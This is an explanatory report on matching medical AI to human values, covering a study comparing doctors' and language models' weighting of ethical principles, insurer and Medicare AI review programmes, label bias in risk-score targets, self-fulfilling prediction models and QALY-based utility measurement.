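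In one case, a psychiatric emergency, the doctor can hold the patient involuntarily or discharge them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose discharge promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and is neutral on the other two. The weights in the table follow from the pooled published profiles of 25 doctors and the published profile of GPT-5.2. The differences between the two options' effects on the four values add up to zero, so only the gaps between weights matter here, and the lowest weight in each row is set to 0.

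| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Discharge | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference (Δ) | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Doctors' weights | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2's weights | 0 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the doctors, the sum is (−2 × 0.32) + 0.21 + (2 × 0.04) − 0 = −0.35. The predicted proportion choosing the hold is 1 / (1 + e^0.35), or 41%. For GPT-5.2, the sum is 0 + 0.63 + (2 × 0.18) − 0.22 = 0.77, which gives 68%.

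The fourth step makes the gap look wider. For the doctors, e^(w / 0.262) is 3.39 for autonomy, 2.23 for beneficence, 1.16 for nonmaleficence and 1 for justice, so autonomy's share is 3.39 / 7.78, or 44%. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 6%. This sevenfold difference in autonomy's share corresponds to a difference of 27 percentage points in how often the doctors and GPT-5.2 would choose the hold.

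The weights also leave much of GPT-5.2's behaviour unexplained. They predict a fairly even split when the tags balance like this, yet in 80% of the cases GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Details that the tags don't record probably determine many of its answers.

### How doctors and models chose

The 25 doctors practised in the United States, mostly at academic medical centres, and each answered all 50 cases without pay. They often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity, was 0.244. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option.

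Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 language models ten times. They measured variation with *entropy*, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they split evenly. The doctors' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the doctors. Without the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one option about 99% of the time.

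The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending an option, so a patient who reads a single answer might not realise that the model nearly always reaches the same conclusion, or that many doctors would disagree with it.

The models' profiles differed considerably from one another. This table includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model that the researchers tested in July 2026.

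| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Individual doctors also varied widely, giving autonomy shares from 17% to 81%. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked whether each model was further from the pooled profile than individual doctors usually are. Eight of the original 12 models fell within the range that covers 95% of doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy much less weight than the doctors did. GPT-5.6 Sol fell just inside the range, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital would therefore need to repeat the test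 after each update.

The finding that most models are within the doctors' range depends partly on the statistical method. Under a second method, which estimates all the profiles together, four more models each had at least an 88% chance of being outside that range. The researchers think this happened because each doctor answered each case only once, so the method pulled the doctors' profiles towards their average and narrowed the range.

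The tags are a more serious weakness. Eight doctors retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and two doctors agreed on average on only 59% of tags. Most disagreements (83%) were about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated it. With the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept the same order for all four. The ranking of models by distance from the doctors changed much less. VALUEPRISM can therefore help a hospital judge which models choose most like these doctors, but it is much less reliable for showing that a particular model puts beneficence first. All eight doctors had helped to build or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree with one another even less.

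A model within the doctors' range could still have a very different effect from a doctor. Suppose doctors split 60 to 40 on a case. Some patients will receive one recommendation and some the other, and anyone can ask for a second opinion. If a health system gives every patient the same model, they will probably all receive the same advice. Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the models were less diverse than the doctors, but diversity among models doesn't help a patient who has access to only one.

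They suggest consulting a jury of several models, although someone would have to choose the members and decide how to count their votes. Developers could also make one model vary its answers to match the doctors' 60–40 split. Patients as a group would receive a realistic mix of advice, but chance would determine the advice each patient received. It would be better to tell the patient that doctors disagree and ask what matters to them.

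### The case for each group

Patients have the strongest claim when a decision mainly affects their own lives. The boy with borderline growth hormone is the one who would have the injections and live with his height. But asking every patient about their values takes time, so researchers often survey a sample and use the average, which can be wrong for an individual patient. A patient's values also can't settle how to spend money that other patients need. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows decline by several months and costs $250,000 a year. Software that considered only the individual patient would recommend it every time, and treating 4,000 people would cost $1 billion a year.

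Clinicians know more about what the options involve, and they have professional duties to patients. A panel of them can rule out treatments that no reasonable doctor would offer. It has less authority over choices among reasonable options, where the 25 doctors in the VALUEPRISM study often disagreed. Their pooled profile is an average that may not match any one doctor's priorities, and a panel with more rural or community doctors might have produced a different average. No patients took part, so a model that matched the panel perfectly could still fail to reflect the values of the people it advises.

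The public has a good claim to decide how to use shared resources. Its members pay through taxes or premiums, and most don't yet know which illnesses they will have, so they have reason to consider many kinds of patient. But the public's average view may neglect people with rare conditions. Opinions also differ from place to place, which is one reason for the *Human Values Project*, an international effort to collect people's clinical decisions. Its leader, Isaac Kohane, is a bioinformatics researcher at Harvard who co-wrote both the growth-hormone article and the VALUEPRISM study.

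*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) focuses on triage, the decision about which patients need care first. A major part of the project would record what laypeople and professionals decide in many clinical situations and what they think the right decision would be. *Harvard Magazine* reports plans to test language models in settings such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to see whether developers can adjust the models to local values.

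Kohane's own small experiment suggests that such adjustment may be difficult. He decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did well on the straightforward pairs, but they agreed with him much less when both patients had acute needs. When he gave the models some of his decisions as examples, GPT-4's choices became more like his, while Claude's became less like his and less consistent. These models are now old, and the standard was one doctor's judgement, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current models would learn a community's values.

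Even a model that learned people's values well might not be fair. If most people in a region would treat boys before girls, a model could match their choices closely and discriminate against girls. Kohane's plan to record what people think is right, as well as what they do, would help where the two differ, but not where people sincerely endorse the discrimination.

The case for measuring the payer's values is that the payer, whether a government or an insurer, has to cover many patients from one budget. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, explains the usual argument for giving payers a say, which is that paying doctors for each service encourages them to order too many services. The patient may not object, since someone else pays most of the bill. However, a payer that saves money by refusing care also benefits from refusing care that patients need.

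Taking a vote among the groups may not produce a clear answer either. Yu and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow on the limits of voting as a way to combine preferences. Suppose the boy's parents, doctor and insurer rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Treat now | Test again | Don't treat |
| Doctor | Test again | Don't treat | Treat now |
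| Insurer | Don't treat | Treat now | Test again |

The insurer puts testing again last because it might have to pay for the tests and then for treatment anyway. Treating now beats testing again by two votes to one, testing again beats not treating by two to one, and not treating beats treating now by two to one. Whichever option they choose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

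A more workable approach is to give each group the part of the decision it is best placed to make. Clinicians could determine which options are medically reasonable. A public process could set the limits on what the health system will pay for, and the payer could apply them. Within those limits, the patient would choose according to their own values. For the boy, the public rule might determine whether insurance covers growth hormone for children with a peak between 7 and 10, and if it does, he and his parents would choose. Software built this way could show that a treatment is reasonable but not covered. If developers instead mixed cost into a single score, the family might think the treatment wouldn't work.

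### Software that serves someone else

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, treats this as a new form of an old problem, which economists call the *principal–agent problem*. The person who makes a decision (the agent) may have different goals from the person it is made for (the principal). In medicine, the agent has usually been a doctor, but Wachter expects it to be software more and more often.

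Wachter's first example is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no warning signs of anything serious. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan, which is expensive and more likely to turn up a harmless abnormality than a useful finding. Software designed to protect the hospital from lawsuits might recommend the scan anyway, as might software designed to raise revenue if the hospital earns money from each scan. Wachter then reverses the incentives with a 58-year-old woman who has obesity, pre-diabetes and early sleep apnoea. Her doctor thinks a GLP-1 drug (a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss) could help her greatly, but a payer would have a financial reason to design its software to advise against it.

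Neither patient could easily tell whom the software was serving, because a recommendation either way can sound medically sensible. Small biases could also move a lot of money. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in approvals across the US health system could redirect billions of dollars. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* that Wachter's remedy is for software to give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. This would help, but the software's designers would still choose which options to list and which to put first. That choice will matter more once the software can prepare the order for a test or drug, since a busy doctor may accept whatever is already on the screen.

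A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. It does this by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

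Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. A forecast based on similar patients may be accurate on average but too short for many of them, so staff who have to meet it may end care for people who need longer.

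The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often quote the 90% figure as the software's error rate, but patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. The low appeal rate suggests that the company had little to lose from a wrong denial. UnitedHealthcare denies using nH Predict in coverage decisions. The case began in November 2023 and was still open in October 2026. It has survived a major legal challenge, and the company has had to hand over internal information.

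### Medicare's WISeR programme

Public insurers use such software too. In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors there need advance approval for procedures that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials say this can reduce fraud and contain costs. Private companies review the requests, and the government has invited them to use AI.

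Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. The intended value is less wasteful care, but the proxy is money not spent, which includes money saved on care that patients needed. For example, if a company received 10% of the savings and Medicare didn't pay for a $2,000 injection, the company would earn $200 whether the injection would have been useless or would have let the patient walk without pain.

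The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs WISeR, added three safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, companies with poor quality scores receive less, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The third safeguard is probably weak. In 2023, patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals overturned roughly 10% of all denials. At that rate, the company's average payment for denying the $2,000 injection would fall only from $200 to about $180.

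WISeR has reduced the use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections near the spine fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other covered services fell by 22% in the WISeR states and 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the falls. However, the effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the missed procedures would have been wasteful. The study therefore supports the claim that WISeR lowers spending on these services, but not yet that it lowers waste.

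Evidence about harm is also incomplete. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, argues on the group's behalf that the first thousand or so pages show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, released over 800 more pages, including CMS's warnings to the companies. Hanson reports that Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also questioned patterns of denials by Virtix Health, the company for Washington state.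 Zyter, the company for Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical reviews.

Hanson points out that these letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. Delays are better documented. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. A long wait can discourage a patient from having a procedure even if the company eventually approves it, and Medicare then saves money without anyone having judged the care wasteful.

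WISeR was still running in November 2026 and is due to continue until the end of 2031. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against considering its repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on December 11.

Whether or not Congress keeps the programme, CMS could change what it rewards. Medicare reimburses its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no direct reason to refuse a request but also little reason to look hard for waste. CMS could instead ask independent doctors to judge a random sample of approvals and denials, and pay the companies according to how often the doctors agree with their decisions. A company would then lose money both for denying an injection that a patient needed and for approving a useless one.

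## Choosing what a model predicts

Suppose a hospital, its patients and their insurers agree that extra nursing support should go to whoever needs it most. The hospital's database has columns for age, diagnoses, prescriptions and bills, but none for need. A developer therefore has to choose an existing column, or build a new one, for the model to predict. Data scientists call this step *problem formulation*.

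Many hospitals choose to predict readmission, a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four common readmission models and raised concerns about the target of all four. Readmission measures how much care people use, which depends on their insurance, their willingness to seek care and what local hospitals offer, as well as on how ill they are. If a man gets worse at home because he can't afford another stay, the database records him as not readmitted. A good model predicts that he won't be readmitted, so he gets no help.

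*Label bias* arises when the target misstates the intended value more for some groups than for others, so that patients in one group rank below equally ill patients in another. If the target understated everyone's need by the same amount, the hospital would still rank its patients correctly.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied commercial software that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates at the time, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

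At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The software prompted primary-care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The researchers used records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, to compare how ill patients were at equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

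Yet the model predicted its target well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against costs would have found almost no racial bias. Both results were possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of their spending went on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went on emergency visits and dialysis. To explain these differences, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport or time off work even when insured, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them.

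To see how the error affects individual patients, suppose a model predicts a patient's cost next year as $1,000, plus half of last year's cost, plus $1,000 for each chronic condition. The programme enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Last year's cost | Predicted cost | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $14,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| B | 4 | $8,000 | $9,000 | No |
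| C | 2 | $16,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

Patients A and B are equally ill, but A saw specialists regularly while B couldn't leave work and missed appointments. Patient C is healthier than both but had an expensive operation. Suppose a model predicts that next year's bills will be $12,000 for A, $9,000 for B and $11,000 for C. Even if all three predictions are exactly right, a programme that selects patients by predicted cost will choose C over B, who is sicker.

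To estimate how many patients like B the hospital was missing, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would probably not close this whole gap, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which a model would have to predict.

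Training models on other targets gives a more realistic idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the top 3% of scores in the remaining third of the data.

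| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and none did badly on the others, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A developer who looked only at overall performance could have found all three targets acceptable and picked cost because insurers already record it.

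Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and training process the same but changed the target to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

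The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for how much the programme would help someone. Health systems assume that people with the greatest needs will benefit most, but someone with five stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's calls than someone with one condition that is out of control. The count also depends on diagnosis, so it may understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

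### When more data makes a model worse

When a developer has to keep a biased target, giving the model extra predictors generally improves its predictions of that target but can make them worse as estimates of the intended value. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

In the paper's main example, courts want to know who will commit another offence, but the records show only who was arrested again. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests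 better and offences worse.

The mathematics compares a model that uses only the predictors X with one that also uses Z, when both learn to predict the proxy. Adding Z changes the mean squared error, measured against the *true* outcome, by

change in error = v − 2c

Here v is the variance that Z adds to the predictions among people who are alike on X, and c is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, both averaged over everyone. Z improves the model only if c is more than half of v, so it can make the model worse even when c is positive. Suppose past spending moves the predictions for otherwise similar patients up or down by 1 unit, so v = 1. If their true need moves by 0.8 units in the same direction, the error falls by 0.6. If it moves by only 0.3 units, the error rises by 0.4, because the predictions exaggerate a real difference.

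Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a predictor if, among people who are alike on the other predictors, it is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. This rule doesn't apply if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, in which case more information generally helps.

They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and one with 128, all describing current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had, and also selected more Black patients.

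For the three invented patients, a model that ignores last year's cost must give A and B the same prediction, because they have the same number of conditions, and will rank both above C. It will predict the three patients' bills less accurately but choose the sicker patients. Leaving out last year's cost is a useful fallback for a hospital that has only cost data, though Zanger-Tishler and colleagues agree that collecting data on a better target is the more direct solution.

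### Comparing targets on a small sample

A hospital may have several possible targets and no agreed measure of need to judge them by. Comparing a model's error rates between groups won't show which target to choose, because the errors are measured against the target itself. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity, which checks whether a target puts similar patients from different groups into the same category.

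AEquity uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction improves as the network trains on more patients, and the shape of this learning curve gives an estimate of how many patients the network needs. AEquity reports that number as a base-2 logarithm. If a target labels some Black and some White patients "high-risk", but one group's records are much harder to learn, the label probably covers different kinds of patient in each group. The researchers recommend the target with the smallest difference between groups.

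Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the care-management data, half Black and half White. When total cost defined the high-risk group, the difference was 0.47, so the network would need about 1.4 times as many patients from one racial group as from the other. When active chronic conditions defined the high-risk group, they detected no difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). In the low-risk group, differences remained for every target, though smallest for chronic conditions.

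This comparison agrees with the earlier study and used only 3% of the available data, but the researchers already knew which target it should favour. A target can also behave similarly across groups without being valid. If it missed depression equally often in Black and White patients, the comparison might not reveal the problem.

The researchers' analysis of a national health survey shows another limit. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 when the target was death within one year and 0.60 when it was death within five. That favours the five-year target, but a hospital that wants to offer palliative care to people in their last year would still need to predict death within one year. AEquity can help a hospital choose among targets that all fit its purpose, and it can show when none of them treats the groups alike. In that case the hospital needs new labels from experts,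 which the researchers acknowledge can be slow and costly to obtain.

### Asking patients about their pain

Obermeyer was also part of a team that found a better target for reading knee X-rays. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in studies of White British populations. Black patients report considerably more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade misses.

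A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would miss whatever the grades miss. The team instead trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people for training and development, and 11,320 images from 1,295 others for testing.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's score instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the network's score explained 43%. Much of the pain that the grade doesn't explain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee.

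The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which suggests that it did not achieve this result just by recognising race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed samples of the same size.

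Pain reports are subjective, but that matters less here because the network's only input is the X-ray. It can learn the effect of a patient's stress only if stress goes along with something visible in the image. The network is still a weak predictor of any one person's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether those extra operations would relieve the pain.

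### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Accuracy can be a poor proxy even when a model predicts an outcome everyone cares about, such as survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can stay accurate, or become more accurate, because doctors who acted on its predictions harmed their patients.

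Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict survival at six months from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts lower survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

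Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 survive | 50 survive | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 survive | 30 survive | 0.70 |

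The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. Here it is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a higher prediction than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the proportion of survivors given the higher one and the proportion of patients who died given the lower one. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives (0.583 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.60. Afterwards, both proportions were 70 out of 100, which gives 0.70. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died within six months.

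A model's measured performance can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall from 40 to 20. The AUC drops to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. The hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance even though it helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

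*Calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, is more informative in these cases. The cancer model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model can stay perfectly calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to investigate what happened to patients. Retraining the cancer model on the new records would make things worse. The model would learn to predict 30% survival and would look well calibrated, while the hospital went on withholding radiotherapy.

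The proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The evidence is mathematical and simulated, with no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The conditions are plausible, though. In the simulations, harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment even when treatment effects were moderate. Doctors also use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid giving intensive treatment to patients who are likely to do badly.

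The cancer model failed because it predicted how long patients would live, while the hospital needed to know how much treatment would extend their lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each option. Such a model would estimate a gain of 0 percentage points for slow-growing tumours and 20 for fast-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the patients who benefit. Suitable data are hard to find, because developers need either large randomised trials with detailed patient records or observational data with no unrecorded factor that affects both who gets treated and who survives.

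### Choosing a target in practice

A hospital planning a care-management programme could start by writing down every plausible target, including ones it doesn't yet record. It should decide at this point whether to look for the patients who are most ill or those the programme would help most. To predict who would benefit, it would need to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

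The next task is to work out who is missing from each target. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check whether the target means the same thing for every group and whether staff measure it the same way.

| Candidate target | Whose need it may understate |
|---|---|
| Total cost | People who have trouble getting care |
| Emergency and hospital costs | People who stay away from hospital when they are ill |
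| Active chronic conditions | People with illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed |
| Patients' reports of their symptoms | People who can't or don't answer the questions |

The hospital can then work out the cost of a direct measure, such as a nurse's assessment at home. If each visit costs $150, assessing 50,000 patients would cost $7.5 million, but assessing 1,000 would cost $150,000. The smaller sample may not be enough to train a model, but it would show which of the cheaper targets comes closest to the nurses' ranking of patients, and which predictors to leave out.

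A random sample of 1,000 patients at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would include only about 120 Black patients, so it would be better to sample each group separately. Nurses should also visit people who have had no recent appointments, since a sample of clinic visitors would leave out many of the patients whose need the cost data understate.

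## Weighing benefits against harms in numbers

Even a model with a well-chosen target gives a doctor only a probability. Suppose a model estimates a 15% risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Advanced surgery could save her life if it is, but would be a needless major operation if the tumour is benign. Whether 15% is high enough to operate depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Medical decision analysis, which Yu and colleagues trace to the 1950s, handles such questions by separating the probability of each outcome from its *utility*, a number expressing how good or bad the outcome is for someone.

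### Three ways to measure a utility

Health economists usually measure utility on a scale where full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than death are negative. They work out the utility of an illness from the choices people make about it.

In the *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living with the illness for certain and a gamble that brings full health with probability p and death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of someone who has no preference at p = 0.8. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the gamble is worth (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8, so the illness has a utility of 0.8. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* objects that people find probabilities difficult and may dislike taking risks. Someone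 who is terrified of dying might refuse the gamble until p reached 0.95, and the method would record a serious illness as mild.

The *time trade-off* uses time instead of risk. The person decides how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness, followed by death. If ten years of frequent headaches seem as good as seven healthy years, the utility of the headaches is 7 / 10 = 0.7. This question is easier to answer than one about risk, but the method assumes that the utility of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts. Researchers also have to choose the number of years. *The time horizon matters* finds that ten is the most common choice, probably because an influential British study used it. Ten years may seem short to a 30-year-old and optimistic to a 90-year-old.

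In a *discrete choice experiment*, many people say which of two health states they would prefer, without naming a probability or a number of years. Suppose 73% would rather be unable to do their usual activities than be in severe pain. In a standard model, the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.0, so severe pain is one unit worse. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* points out that this scale has no anchor, so researchers need other questions to locate death and full health on it. If death is 2 units below severe pain and 5 below full health, setting death at 0 and full health at 1 makes each unit worth 0.2. Severe pain then has a utility of 0.4, and being unable to do usual activities has a utility of 0.6.

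### From a questionnaire to a QALY

Few clinics have time for such interviews, so researchers usually give patients a short questionnaire and look up the utility. One such questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems), which gives a five-digit profile between 11111 and 55555. A *value set* converts the profile into a utility by subtracting an amount for each problem, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains.

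Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, estimated these amounts from an online survey of 874 people. By their averages, someone with moderate pain and slight problems with mobility, usual activities and anxiety (profile 21232) has a utility of

1 − 0.055 − 0 − 0.048 − 0.136 − 0.049 = 0.712

A *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life-year, is a year of life multiplied by its utility. Suppose a drug prevents frequent headaches for ten years and costs £75,000 more than existing care. If life with the headaches has a utility of 0.7, the drug raises the value of those years from 7 QALYs to 10, a gain of 3. If a standard gamble had given a utility of 0.8, the gain would be only 2. Ignoring any discount for later years, the drug costs £25,000 per QALY by the first estimate and £37,500 by the second.

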